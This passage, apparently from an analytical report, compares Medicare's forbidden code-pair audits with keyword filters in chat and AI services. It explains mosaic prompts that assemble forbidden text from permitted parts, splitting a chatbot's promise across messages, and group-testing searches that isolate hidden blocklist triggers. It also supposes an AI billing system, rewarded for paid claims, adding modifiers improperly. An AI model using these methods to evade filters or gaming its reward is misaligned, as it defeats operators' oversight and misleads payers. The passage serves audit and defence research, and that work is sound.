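Several procedure codes can fill the same role in a forbidden pair, even though codes do not have synonyms the way words do. The codes for wound repair, for example, run from 12001 to 13153, depending on the repair. A rule that pairs an operation with one of these codes does not match a claim that pairs the operation with another, even though the price of the operation covers either repair. A payer can list every repair code against every operation, but this makes the table much longer. For free text, an operator can group known synonyms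 and write the rule over groups, which takes fewer entries but still misses unlisted synonyms.

### A whole built from permitted parts

A claim can also avoid a listed item by naming its parts instead. GAO's 1995 report illustrates this with a heart test in which the patient wears a portable recorder, often called a Holter monitor. Code 93224 covers the whole test, and three other codes cover its parts. *New Long-Term Continuous Electrocardiogram (ECG) Monitoring Codes*, a 2021 letter from the American College of Cardiology and Heart Rhythm Society to a Medicare contractor, describes these parts. Under 93225, a technician fits the monitor and teaches the patient to use it; under 93226, a technician scans the recording and drafts a report; and under 93227, a physician interprets the results.

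Suppose a payer's table pairs 93224 with each of the three parts, so that nobody can charge for both the whole test and a part of it. The table below shows what happens to four claims, each from one practice for one test.

| Codes on the claim | Work done | Policy | The three pair rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93224 | Whole test | Permits | Pass |
| 93224, 93225 | Whole test | Forbids | Stop |
| 93225, 93226 | Recording and scan only | Permits | Pass |
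| 93225, 93226, 93227 | Whole test | Forbids | Pass |

All three rules include code 93224. The last claim does not contain that code, so none of the rules can fire on it. GAO calls this practice fragmentation.

The payer needs a rule that covers all three codes. A pair rule that matched two of the last claim's three codes would stop that claim, but it would also stop a practice that did only those two parts and left the third to someone else. Even a three-code rule would only detect the problem, and the practice should still be paid the price of 93224 because it did perform the test. As GAO points out, the software must recognise that the parts add up to a comprehensive service, then substitute a code that was not on the claim.

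The coding policy is still in place. The two cardiology societies wrote that a single practice providing all the components reports 93224, and CMS tells physicians in its 2026 Medicaid manual not to "fragment a procedure into component parts". Noridian's *Electrocardiographic Monitoring Services Billing* still lists 93224 as the code for the whole test.

However, practices may no longer have an incentive to split the test. GAO described the comprehensive code as less expensive than the three parts together. *Medicare Fast Facts* (2021), a summary of Medicare prices by the monitoring company BioTel Heart, gives average office prices of $21.28, $43.27 and $19.19 for the parts. These add up to $83.74, the same as the price of the comprehensive code, 93224, so a practice gained nothing that year by splitting the test. The codes illustrate how a whole can pass when it is submitted as parts, but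 they are not evidence that Medicare is losing money on this test today.

A reply can likewise promise a refund without using the word "refund", as in "I have cancelled the charge. The £40 will go back to your card on Friday." The shop could block any reply that contains "cancelled", "charge" and "card", but that rule might also block a harmless reply to a customer whose card has expired.

### Combinations spread over several outputs

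Suppose the assistant sends "You asked for a refund of £40" as one message and "I have approved your request" as the next. A filter that checks each message separately never finds "refund" and "approved" together. In the notation above, neither *C(x₁)* nor *C(x₂)* contains the whole rule, although their union does. Adding more combinations to the list would not help, because the filter would still compare each rule with only one message at a time.

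Medicaid's pair rules are similarly limited to services that the same physician provides to the same patient on the same date. CMS tells physicians not to spread services over different dates to avoid the rules, which would be unnecessary if the rules worked across dates. But the price of an operation usually covers related care for a set number of days before and after it, and a surgeon who bills separately for that care is paid twice. In GAO's sample of 50 patients, the 40,000 proposed pairs would have caught none of these violations.

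Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make a general argument about combinations of outputs from language models. It starts from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and on how they fit together. Write a forbidden text *w* as

*w* = *S*({*e₁*, *e₂*, …, *eₙ*}),

where *S* is the structure and each *eᵢ* is a part that the policy permits by itself. A user who knows the structure can obtain the parts in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. The filter can check that each part is permitted, but it has no access to the other parts or to the structure. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt.

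The argument applies to filters that judge meaning as well as to blocklists, because each part really is permitted and allowing it is not a mistake. An operator could forbid the parts too, but almost any useful text shares parts with some forbidden text. In the extreme case, the parts are single letters, and a model that could not output letters would be useless.

Glukhov and colleagues also consider a filter that permits only two different outputs. Two outputs are enough to encode any text in binary, so a sufficiently capable model could still convey a forbidden text over many conversations. At eight bits per character, the 19 characters of "We will refund you." would take 152 replies. This extreme case assumes that the model can follow the necessary instructions without error and that no filter on requests blocks those instructions. A filter that permits only one output would be safe, but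 the assistant would then give every user the same reply.

How much this matters depends on what the user already knows. Someone who spells out a secret from letters must already know it, so they learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the practical risk needs a case-by-case assessment. They show that separate checks cannot guarantee that a combination is safe, but they do not measure how often users assemble one. The shop's problem is easier to trigger than their attack, because a customer who reads two consecutive messages needs no special knowledge to combine them. Software can also do the combining. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of an email tool that takes a model's outputs as instructions and may combine permitted ones into a forbidden action.

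A filter could keep a history and match its rules against everything the assistant has sent to a customer, which would stop the two-message promise. Glukhov and colleagues recommend monitoring users as one of several ordinary security measures. They leave filters that draw on several sources of information out of their formal analysis, but expect mosaic prompts to work against those too, partly because a user can open a second account or get some of the parts from another company's model.

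Using history also requires the operator to store, for each customer, every item that appears in any rule, for as long as the combination matters. This is easy for a shop with one pair of words, but with thousands of rules on sensitive subjects, the stored items would amount to a record of what each customer has discussed, which the operator would have to protect. To catch people who use several accounts, the operator would also have to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

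False alarms also increase as a history grows, because new content can add matches but never remove them. A history with *m* different items contains *m*(*m* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 10 items make 45 pairs and 100 items make 4,950. If each harmless pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a rule by accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from about 0.4% with 10 items to 39% with 100. For example, a customer might ask about a refund in March and have a change of address approved in June, which could match a rule meant to catch approved refunds. The shop can delete items after a week to avoid such matches, but it will then miss a promise spread over a longer period.

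Medicare checks heart-monitoring claims against the patient's history. According to Noridian's billing page, the codes belong in sets, and providers cannot complete two sets within 29 days of each other. The claims system checks hospital and physician claims nationwide for overlaps, so it can deny a claim because of another provider's billing. Providers cannot appeal these denials and may have to telephone Noridian to find out whose claim caused the conflict. Questions about the denials are among the most common its contact centre receives. Each Medicare claim identifies the patient, but a shop may be unable to tell whether two chatbot conversations are with the same customer.

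## Audits of pair rules in medical billing

Medicare calls its table of forbidden code pairs the National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI). To measure what gets past Medicare's billing rules, some auditors ran paid claims through an outside company's software and found hundreds of millions of dollars a year that Medicare's own checks had let through. Others compared paid claims with patients' medical records and found violations of rules already in the table. Medicare had nearly always paid these because a doctor or hospital had added a modifier that overrides the rule.

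### How the table works

In 1991, the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the predecessor of CMS, told the insurance companies that process Medicare claims to develop checks on combinations of codes. It hired a contractor to extend the checks in 1994 and put the national table into use in January 1996. HCFA told GAO that the table saved Medicare about $217 million that year.

Every rule has a column one code and a column two code. If a doctor, hospital or other care provider reports both for the same patient on the same day, CMS pays for the column one code and denies the column two code, unless the claim has a suitable modifier.

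For example, in a heart biopsy, a doctor removes a small piece of heart tissue through a catheter, a thin tube threaded into the heart. In a right heart catheterisation, the doctor uses a catheter to measure pressures and see how well the heart is pumping. Doctors routinely do both in one session after a heart transplant to look for signs of rejection, and the price of the biopsy generally covers the catheterisation. The biopsy is therefore in column one and the catheterisation in column two.

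| Codes on the claim | What the pair rule lets Medicare pay for |
|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy |
| Biopsy, catheterisation | Biopsy only |
| Biopsy, catheterisation with a suitable modifier | Both |

A chatbot filter usually withholds the whole reply when it finds a match. Medicare's software removes one code and Medicare pays for the rest, so a mistaken match costs the provider part of a bill.

Billing modifiers can set a pair rule aside because two services that normally overlap sometimes don't. Thirty-five modifiers could do this when the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits Medicare, examined them for *Use of Modifier 59 to Bypass Medicare's National Correct Coding Initiative Edits* (2005). Modifier 59 accounted for two-thirds of the money paid through these modifiers. It means that the service was distinct from the others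 that day, for example because it took place in a different session, at a different body site or through a different incision. If a nurse places a catheter for an infusion, the price of the infusion covers the placement. If the nurse places another catheter at a different site later that day, the provider can bill for that placement with modifier 59.

The payment software can check whether the claim has the modifier, but not whether there was another catheter. The shop would face the same problem if it let its assistant mark replies as quotations and set the filter to ignore the word "refund" in marked replies. The filter would then depend on the assistant to mark replies correctly.

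CMS decides pair by pair whether to allow such exceptions. Each rule has an indicator: 0 means that no modifier can set the rule aside, 1 means that a modifier can, and 9 means that the question does not apply. According to HCC Buddy's *CMS's July NCCI update adds 2,199 practitioner edit pairs* (2026), 424 of the pairs added in July 2026 had indicator 0 and 1,775 (81%) had indicator 1. A provider can therefore get past those 1,775 rules by adding a two-character modifier to the claim, even if the services were not distinct.

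### How the table changes

CMS revises the table every quarter and posts the changes about a month before they take effect. The April counts below come from *Quarterly code edits are out* (Scott, 2026), and the July counts come from HCC Buddy's tally of CMS's change file for practitioners.

| Update | Pairs added | Pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3,759 | 4,863 |
| July 2026 | 2,199 | 708 |

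CMS changed the hospital table by almost the same amount in July, adding 2,177 pairs and deleting 704. Other quarters have had many more changes. In July 2025 CMS added more than 29,000 pairs, according to DecisionHealth's *CMS focuses on PCM, AV codes in the Q3 NCCI update* (2025).

New procedure codes can take effect before CMS has written any pair rules for them. DecisionHealth's *New coding guidance* (2026) reported that the January 2026 update had no pair rules for the procedure codes that took effect that day. A later update can add the missing pairs, but it usually won't recover money already paid, because CMS tells its contractors not to search old claims after an update, either to take back payments or to make new ones. The contractors adjust a claim only if someone points it out to them.

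CMS corrects past claims when it decides that a rule was wrong. In July 2023 it introduced rules that paired presumptive drug tests, which screen for drugs, with definitive tests, which identify the particular drug. These rules overblocked claims nationwide for three months, until CMS withdrew them in its next quarterly table. CMS backdated the withdrawal to July and had contractors adjust the claims so that laboratories could be paid.

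### GAO's test with four commercial systems

A second-detector audit takes items that one filter has passed, runs them through an independent filter, and counts what the second filter catches. GAO organised such an audit for its 1995 report on Medicare claims, before the NCCI took effect. At that time, the insurance companies that processed Medicare claims wrote their own programs to enforce HCFA's list of forbidden combinations.

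GAO asked four companies that sold claims-checking software to reprocess samples of over 200,000 claims that Medicare had paid in the first nine months of 1993. Each company received a different sample, covering about 24,000 patients. GAO limited the software to four kinds of overbilling:

- unbundling a comprehensive service
- billing separately for care included in the price of an operation
- billing twice for a procedure that the provider performed once
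- billing for an assistant surgeon when the operation did not call for one

On average, the software would have cut Medicare's spending on physician services and supplies by about 1.8%, with results from the four companies ranging from 1.4% to 2.2%. GAO put the savings at $452 million for the nine months and scaled this up to $603 million for all of 1993. The software adjusted only 4% of the claims, and 92% of providers in the sample had billed correctly throughout. Unbundling and charges for care included in an operation made up 93% of the savings.

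The 1.8% is an estimate of the leaked share. GAO could not calculate a leak rate because it did not know how much improper billing Medicare's own programs had already stopped.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Let *f* be the share of the paid money that the second detector flags, *p* the share of the flagged money that really violates the policy, and *r* the share of all the leaked money that the detector finds. Then

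leaked share = *f* × *p* ÷ *r*.

GAO's estimate is right if *p* and *r* are both 100%, or if the two kinds of error cancel out. If a fifth of the flagged money was properly payable, *p* is 80%. The leaked share would then be 1.6% if the software found nine-tenths of the leaks, or about 2.9% if it found half.

GAO partly checked *p*. It reviewed a random sample of the claims each company had flagged, and confirmed that every adjustment followed the software's rules and that medical documentation supported those rules. The rules were not always Medicare's, because GAO wanted to compare Medicare with private insurers.

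GAO's report described an assistant surgeon who billed separately for care that the software treated as part of the price of the operation. A HCFA official replied that Medicare allowed such payments. GAO answered that private insurers enforced the limit on assistants and that Medicare was losing money by not doing the same. That may have been a good reason to change the policy, but a payment that the policy permits is not a leak, even if it is wasteful.

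GAO also didn't deduct the money that providers would win back on appeal. For example, a provider who used the wrong code for a payable service could correct it and get paid. But GAO also switched off some software features that would have found more, such as checks of whether a procedure suits the patient's age and sex, and searches for suspicious patterns in past claims. Nobody knows which effect was larger. Six insurers that used such software told GAO that it saved them between 1% and 2% of payments. This makes 1.8% a more plausible measure of savings, but those insurers were enforcing their own policies.

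### The Iowa test

HCFA addressed part of this objection when it tested a commercial system at its claims-processing site in Iowa from September 1996 to December 1997. A team of officials and staff from the site and the software company checked the system's payment rules for conflicts with Medicare's manuals.

They found that the commercial system paid more than Medicare in some cases and less in others. When two procedures could not properly be billed together, the commercial system paid for the more expensive one, while Medicare paid for the cheaper one. The commercial system also refused some payments to assistant surgeons that Medicare allowed, an issue on which HCFA had challenged GAO. The company then changed its rules to match Medicare's.

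HCFA ran the system on a national sample of paid claims that had already been through the NCCI table. According to GAO's 1998 report, HCFA estimated that the system could save up to $465 million a year on top of what the table already saved. The total combines two types of rule:

| Rules | Estimated savings | Matched to Medicare's policy? |
|---|---|---|
| NCCI pair table, in 1996 | $217 million | Yes, HCFA's own rules |
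| Commercial rules comparing procedures with each other | $205 million a year | Yes |
| Commercial rules comparing diagnoses with procedures | $260 million a year | Not yet |

More than half of the $465 million came from diagnosis-to-procedure rules, which flag treatments that don't fit the patient's illness. GAO's example is a corneal transplant for a patient with pneumonia. The NCCI table compares procedures only with other procedures, so it could not have caught these claims however many pairs HCFA had added. HCFA had not finished checking whether Medicare's policy forbade the combinations these rules flagged, and it warned that the savings might shrink after the check.

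The $205 million is the better measure of what the pair table missed, since it covers the same kinds of violation and the team had matched the rules to Medicare's policy. It also makes a rough leak rate possible, because HCFA had an estimate of what the table stopped. If the two amounts include all the violations and nothing else, the leak rate by value was

205 ÷ (205 + 217) = 49%.

The table let through about half of the improper billing it was meant to stop. GAO did not calculate this figure, and it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The two amounts may cover different periods, and violations that both systems missed would raise the share let through. Successful appeals would also change it, because HCFA had not deducted them from the commercial system's figures. GAO reviewed HCFA's savings reports but did not verify the sample of claims behind them.

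The leaked share was much smaller. Medicare paid about $44 billion for physicians' services in fiscal year 1997, so $205 million was roughly 0.5% of that total and $465 million was roughly 1.1%.

The Iowa figures don't show how the $205 million got through. Some claims would have contained pairs that nobody had listed. This had happened in GAO's earlier comparison, where a draft of the table lacked most of the unbundled codes that one company had found. Other claims may have contained listed pairs with a modifier. Auditors had to look at medical records to find out whether a modifier was justified.

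### Checking modifier 59 against medical records

In a record-review audit, people compare a sample of paid claims with the documents that should support them. This is slower than running more software, but a reviewer can see things that the codes on a claim don't show, such as whether a doctor made one incision or two.

For its 2005 report on modifier 59, HHS OIG searched every fiscal year 2003 claim for physician and similar services to find listed code pairs that Medicare had paid only because the provider had added modifier 59. After exclusions such as payments of $24 or less, 3.4 million pairs remained. Medicare had paid $227 million for the column two services in those pairs.

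HHS OIG drew a sample of 350 pairs from these, taking more from groups that it suspected of high error rates, and then weighted the results to represent the whole. It excluded six pairs because it could not locate the providers and three more because the records were unavailable for a valid reason or arrived too late, which left 341. Experienced medical coders reviewed 335 of them. For the other six, the provider did not send the records, and HHS OIG counted the services as undocumented.

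They found that 40% of the pairs failed Medicare's requirements, which HHS OIG estimated had cost $59 million in improper payments.

| Reason for failure | Share of pairs | 95% confidence interval | Improper payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services not distinct | 15% | 10–19% | $31 million |
| One or both services not documented | 12% | 8–16% | $16 million |
| Provider should have used a different code | 7% | 4–11% | Not estimated |
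| Records too poor to decide | 5% | 2–7% | $9 million |
| Provider sent no records | 1% | 0–3% | $3 million |
| All failures | 40% | 34–46% | $59 million |

HHS OIG groups the four middle rows as services "not adequately documented", which together make up 25% of pairs and $28 million.

The leaked share was 15% or 40%, depending on the policy. If the policy is "do not pay twice for the same work", only the 15% clearly violate it, because a doctor who did two separate procedures but kept poor notes has not been paid twice for the same work. But Medicare also requires providers to document what they bill for, and all 40% break some part of that wider policy. Measured in money, the leaked share under the wider policy is 26% ($59 million of $227 million). This is lower than 40% partly because HHS OIG did not put a price on pairs where the provider should have used a different code, or where only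 the column one service lacked documentation.

Even the 15% includes some failures of record-keeping. Of the 62 pairs in the sample that counted as not distinct, eight were for two kinds of physical therapy, and the records did not show that the therapist had provided them in different 15-minute periods. Another six were for chemotherapy and an infusion, and the records did not show whether the nurse had given one after the other. Some of these services may have been separate.

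Other cases were clearer. Thirteen of the 62 pairs were for a bone marrow biopsy and a bone marrow aspiration, which draws out fluid. In all 13, the doctor had done both in the same session through the same incision, so Medicare should have paid for only one.

Five code pairs, including the ones for bone marrow, physical therapy and chemotherapy, made up 53% of the services that were not distinct (confidence interval 39% to 68%). Within those five, 29% of services were not distinct, compared with 9% in all other pairs. Although the 53% is uncertain, it suggests that payers can find many of these errors by reviewing a small part of a very large table.

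HHS OIG also found a mistake that software could have caught without any medical records. Under Medicare's manual, providers should attach modifier 59 to the column two code. In 11% of the 3.4 million pairs, the provider had attached it only to the column one code, and Medicare had paid $27 million for these pairs anyway. CMS agreed that its contractors should pay only when the modifier was on the correct code, but said it could not add a check for this at the time.

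Between 2002 and 2004, only 11 of Medicare's 56 contractors reviewed claims with modifier 59 for misuse. About a third of their 32 reviews found error rates of 40% or more among the providers examined, including three that found rates of nearly 100% for the bone marrow pair. Five reviews found no errors.

### Heart biopsies billed with catheterisation

Twelve years later, the Inspector General's office applied the same method to the pair in the earlier example. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Nationwide Generally Did Not Comply With Medicare Requirements for Billing* (2017) covers 6,018 right heart catheterisations that 140 hospitals billed with a heart biopsy for the same patient on the same day in 2011 and 2012. Medicare paid $11.2 million for the catheterisations.

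Medical reviewers examined the records for 100 of these catheterisations and found that Medicare should not have paid separately for 92. HHS OIG estimated total overpayments of $7.6 million, or 68% of what Medicare had paid for the catheterisations.

Officials at many of the hospitals defended their bills, saying the catheterisation was a separate procedure because the doctor had taken additional steps, such as measuring pressures in the heart. HHS OIG accepted that these steps may have been reasonable and necessary. But the main purpose of the catheterisation was to obtain the biopsy, and the price of the biopsy already covered the catheterisation. In the eight correct cases, the doctor had another reason for the catheterisation. One patient, for example, had a biopsy as a routine check for rejection and a catheterisation to rule out a different heart problem.

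The 92% figure is far higher than the 40% in the 2005 audit, but the difference does not show that misuse of modifier 59 became more common. HHS OIG chose this pair because previous reviews had found hospitals billing it incorrectly, whereas the 2005 audit covered all the listed pairs that allowed a modifier.

### Permitted exceptions and gaps in the table

Nearly all the improper payments in these two audits were made through exceptions that CMS permits. Every pair in the 2005 sample was already in the table, had an indicator that allowed a modifier, and carried modifier 59. In the 2017 audit, the hospital had added modifier 59 in 87 of the 92 incorrect cases. Adding more pairs to the table would not have stopped any of these payments.

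In the other five cases in 2017, neither code had modifier 59, so the rule should have stopped the payment for catheterisation, but Medicare paid for both procedures. One Medicare contractor blamed the timing of software updates, which CMS often applies retroactively. A rule can therefore fail because the claims software is out of date, even when the table contains the right pair and nobody has claimed an exception.

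Neither audit could have found a forbidden pair missing from the table, because HHS OIG looked only at pairs the table covered. So the audits don't show that exceptions let through more money than gaps in the table do. The national estimates were $59 million for modifier 59 in 2003 and $205 million for everything the commercial procedure rules found in the Iowa test. But these estimates come from different years and methods, and some claims in the Iowa sample may have passed because of a modifier.

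CMS could close the exception completely by changing every indicator to 0, but it would then refuse to pay for services that really were distinct. In the 2005 audit, that would have meant denying the 60% of pairs that met the requirements as well as the 40% that didn't. CMS instead chose to ask for more detail, and since January 2015 it has offered four narrower modifiers. These indicate a separate encounter, a separate part of the body, a separate practitioner or an unusual service that did not overlap with the other. Providers should use one of these where it fits, but CMS still accepts modifier 59. The narrower modifiers make a false claim easier to check against the record, though the payment software still accepts the modifiers without verifying them.

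### What the official improper-payment rate measures

Medicare publishes a much larger figure each year for payments that break its rules. In fiscal year 2026, an estimated 7.32% of payments in traditional Medicare, where the government pays providers directly, were improper, totaling $33.96 billion, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). The estimate is based on claims from July 2024 to June 2025. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, for fiscal year 2025 and 7.66%, or $31.70 billion, for 2024.

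CMS counts any payment that fails to meet a program requirement as improper, including underpayments and payments whose records were insufficient to tell whether they were proper. Across its programs, insufficient documentation accounts for most improper payments. The 7.32% figure is therefore not the leaked share of the pair rules, since a claim for a single service with a missing record counts as improper even though no pair rule could apply to it.

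GAO's 1998 report cites an Inspector General's estimate that Medicare made about $23 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 1996, of which about $1 billion, or around 4%, came from incorrect coding by physicians. That $1 billion includes coding errors that do not involve pairs, such as billing for a more complex service than the doctor provided. The sums and the methods have changed since then, so the 4% cannot be applied to the $33.96 billion.

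### Error, lawful optimisation and fraud

Payment software treats a pair of codes the same way whether they appear together on a claim because of a mistake, a legitimate billing choice or a deliberate lie.

GAO notes that providers often have difficulty finding the right codes because the coding system is complicated and a substantial number of codes change every year. The hospitals in the heart biopsy audit gave a reason for billing as they did, and HHS OIG attributed the errors to hospitals incorrectly considering the procedures distinct, without accusing them of fraud.

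Lawful optimisation means collecting everything that the policy allows. For example, HCC Buddy advises medical practices to read the list of pairs that CMS has deleted, because a practice may still be leaving a service off its bills under a rule that no longer exists. A practice that follows this advice, or that starts adding modifier 59 to services that really were distinct, will receive more money for the same work without violating the policy. An insurer would see higher bills, but none of the increase would be a leak.

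Fraud requires intent, which a medical record rarely shows. If a doctor bills for a biopsy and an aspiration done through the same incision, the record can show that the modifier was wrong but not whether the doctor knew. HHS OIG also excluded providers already under investigation from both of its modifier audits, so its estimates leave out some of the providers most likely to have committed fraud.

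CMS says that its improper-payment rate does not measure fraud. In November 2026, GAO criticised the agency for not distinguishing enough between improper payments and fraud when it looks for weaknesses in Medicare. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Changes to CMS Medicare Fraud Risk Process* (2026), CMS scores each weakness partly by how likely it is to cause improper payments, but does not separately score the likelihood of fraud. The CMS centre responsible could not tell GAO how many of the weaknesses it had identified were related to fraud. The health department rejected GAO's recommendation to add full fraud assessments to the process.

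### Claims drafted by AI

No published study measures how often AI-drafted claims violate Medicare's coding policy and still pass its pair rules. The audits described above cover claims from 1993 to 2012, before today's language models existed, so their error rates may not hold for AI-drafted claims.

Tests of coding accuracy would not fill this gap by themselves, because they typically check whether a program picks the codes that match a doctor's notes. In the heart biopsy audit, the hospitals had generally performed both procedures, and each code correctly named one of them. The violation was charging separately for both. A program that made the same mistake on every claim could still score perfectly unless the test also checked which codes belong on a bill together and whether a modifier was justified.

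Changes in billing intensity, the average amount that providers charge per visit or patient, are also hard to interpret. If bills rise after a clinic starts using AI, the program may be recording work that doctors used to leave out, which is lawful optimisation. It may also be making errors, or someone may have set it up to overcharge. An auditor would have to compare the bills with what happened to the patients to tell these apart.

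A provider can check a draft claim against the pair table before submitting it, and an AI system could do this automatically. If the system drafts a claim for a heart biopsy and a catheterisation and the check fails, it can remove the catheterisation or add modifier 59. Both versions pass, but if the doctor did the catheterisation only to obtain the biopsy, the policy requires removing it. Rewarding the system for getting claims paid would create an incentive to add the modifier instead, so a low rate of denied claims would not be good evidence that the system codes correctly.

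The method from the 2005 audit would suit this problem. Auditors could take a random sample of AI-drafted claims in which a modifier had set a pair rule aside, have experienced coders compare them with the medical records, and do the same for claims that people had drafted. They would need to know which claims AI had drafted and have a reliable account of the treatment. A reliable account could be hard to get when an AI system writes the doctor's notes as well as the bill. If the system wrongly recorded a second incision in the notes and therefore added modifier 59, the claim would match the record and the coders would mark it as correct.

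## Audits of keyword filters in chat and AI services

Companies that run chat apps and AI assistants usually keep their blocklists secret, whereas anyone can download Medicare's table of forbidden pairs. Medicare's auditors could also sample claims it had paid, but outsiders auditing a chat or AI service have no passed outputs to run through a second detector. They can only send messages and see which ones arrive. Researchers have mostly developed this kind of audit on Chinese services, because China holds companies liable for what appears on their platforms and many of those companies use keyword lists to comply.

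### Hidden combinations on WeChat

WeChat checks messages on its own servers, so researchers cannot extract its keyword blocklist from the app. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent 26,821 keywords from other Chinese apps' blocklists through WeChat. The filter applied only to accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers. WeChat did not notify the sender or the recipient when it blocked a message.

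In June 2016, the researchers found only two keywords blocked in private WeChat chats. These were the simplified and traditional Chinese forms of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government suppresses. By August, WeChat no longer blocked either. It filtered group chats more heavily. To save time, the researchers pasted a few hundred keywords into one message, and if it failed to arrive, they sent half of the list at a time to find the cause.

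Researchers found that WeChat blocked some messages even though each keyword in them got through when sent alone. WeChat was using combination rules, which block a message only if it contains every component, so testing single words would have missed them. One rule blocked any group message containing "six four" (which refers to the crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests on 4 June 1989), "student" and "democracy movement", even a harmless message about a birthday.

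A tester can find a combination rule only by sending a message that contains all of its components. News articles work well because they tend to bring together the words that a censor would pair. In *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020) sent the text of articles about the Chinese Communist Party's congress of October 2017 to a WeChat group chat of three test accounts. They kept to an average of 230 articles a day because WeChat permanently banned accounts that sent messages too fast. The blocked articles yielded 531 keyword combinations related to the congress.

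They kept resending those combinations, and about a year after the congress, 75.7% no longer triggered the filter. The Great Firewall, which filters internet traffic crossing China's border, has changed too. In *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese*, Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) retested 451 keywords that another researcher had found blocked in 2014, and only 78 were still consistently blocked. They also found that the Firewall blocked only 8% of the keywords on chat apps' lists. One operator's list is therefore a poor guide to another's, so Citizen Lab's borrowed keywords probably missed many of WeChat's rules in 2016.

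### Narrowing a message down to its trigger

When an article fails to arrive, the auditor knows that it contains all the words in at least one blocking rule, but not which words those are. *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (Xiong and Knockel, 2019) borrows ideas from group testing, which was first used on blood samples. A laboratory can mix many people's samples, test the mixture, and test smaller groups only if the result is positive.

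Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) describes an updated version of the method. Suppose a shop's filter has a hidden rule that stops any reply containing "approved", "card" and "refund". It has stopped a reply of 1,024 characters that contains each word once, in that order. The auditor can find the rule as follows:

1. Send the first 512 characters. They pass, so the rule needs something from the second half.
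2. Send the first 768 characters. The filter stops them, so they contain everything the rule needs.
3. Keep halving the range. After ten tests, the auditor has the shortest opening of the reply that the filter still stops. It ends with the "d" of "refund".
4. Trim from the other side to find where that component begins.
5. Send "refund" alone. It passes, so the rule has more components. Keep "refund" in every test message and repeat the search on the text before it, which gives "card" and then "approved".
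6. Stop when the components found so far are enough to trigger the filter.

Each search takes ten tests because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so finding three components takes about 30. Finding *k* components in *N* characters takes about *k* × log₂ *N* tests, plus a few to find the other end of each component and to check whether the rule is complete. Doubling the length of the reply adds one test per component.

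No method that gets a yes or no from each message could do much better. There are 178,433,024 ways to choose three positions from 1,024, and 27 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 134,217,728 possibilities, so the worst case needs at least 28 messages.

Xiong and Knockel's method needed 10.3% as many messages as the previous method. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the new method averaged about 35 messages per article and the older one about 343, and the older one gave a wrong result in 44% of test cases. These errors came mainly from components that appeared more than once. If "refund" appears in both halves of a reply, deleting either half still leaves a copy, so testing the two deletions separately can suggest that neither half matters.

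Isolating the trigger also prevents wrong explanations. In 2022 a journalist noticed that search on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, was censoring both the word "potato" and a Chinese nickname for Justin Trudeau that means "little potato". Citizen Lab explains that the filter blocked "potato" because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana, not because of any connection to Trudeau.

### When the filter's answers mislead

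The halving method assumes that the same message always gets the same verdict, which is not true of the Great Firewall. Rambert and colleagues found that the Firewall missed up to 25% of the requests they expected it to block and blocked 1–3% of those they expected to pass. For 90 seconds after a block, it also stopped 50–75% of harmless requests between the same two computers.

One wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half of the text. If each of 30 tests independently had a 2% chance of a wrong verdict, the chance of at least one error would be about 45%. Rambert and colleagues therefore repeated each request until they got the same response ten times in a row. After a block, they waited until ten harmless requests in a row had succeeded.

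Researchers found by accident that the Firewall used a longer list when a request contained the English word "search". An auditor who puts every keyword into the same surrounding text could easily miss such a rule.

Another problem is that blocking rules can have exceptions. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China*, isolated 173 blocked combinations in an email service run by Tencent, the owner of WeChat. Some of these rules did not apply if the email also contained certain other words. One rule had 38 such exceptions, and the researchers could not explain why the exceptions existed.

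These exceptions complicate the search, because deleting text may remove an exception and activate a second rule partway through. The result can then include words that are not needed to trigger the filter. To remove them, Knockel and Ruan reran the search on each result until it stopped changing.

### Blocking in five Chinese AI services

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested chatbots from Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance (Doubao), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which appeared at a security conference in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions on sensitive subjects, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They sent the resulting 240 queries to every service five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, starting a new chat for each query.

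A program typed the questions into each service's ordinary web page while the researchers decrypted the traffic reaching their own computer. This let them compare what the service sent with what the page displayed, and helped them distinguish a filter's block from a refusal written by the model.

The audit found blocks at three stages: when the question arrived, around a web search, and while the model was answering. The last column of the table gives the share of each service's blocks that occurred while the model was answering.

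| Service | Queries blocked at least once, of 240 | Share of blocks at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 (78%) | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | 11% |

Because the researchers chose questions likely to trigger censorship, these percentages do not apply to ordinary conversations.

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question on arrival, it did so in all five runs. Baidu's chatbot blocked only one question at this stage, though it stopped others just before searching the web. Every question blocked at either point contained a keyword or combination of keywords that triggered the filter when the researchers sent it alone. A blocklist would produce this result, but a learned classifier could also react to a short phrase.

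Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. In English, Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but it usually answered both fully in Chinese. Alibaba may have considered those answers acceptable, so they were not necessarily leaks. Still, an auditor who tested only one language would get a misleading picture of the filtering in the other.

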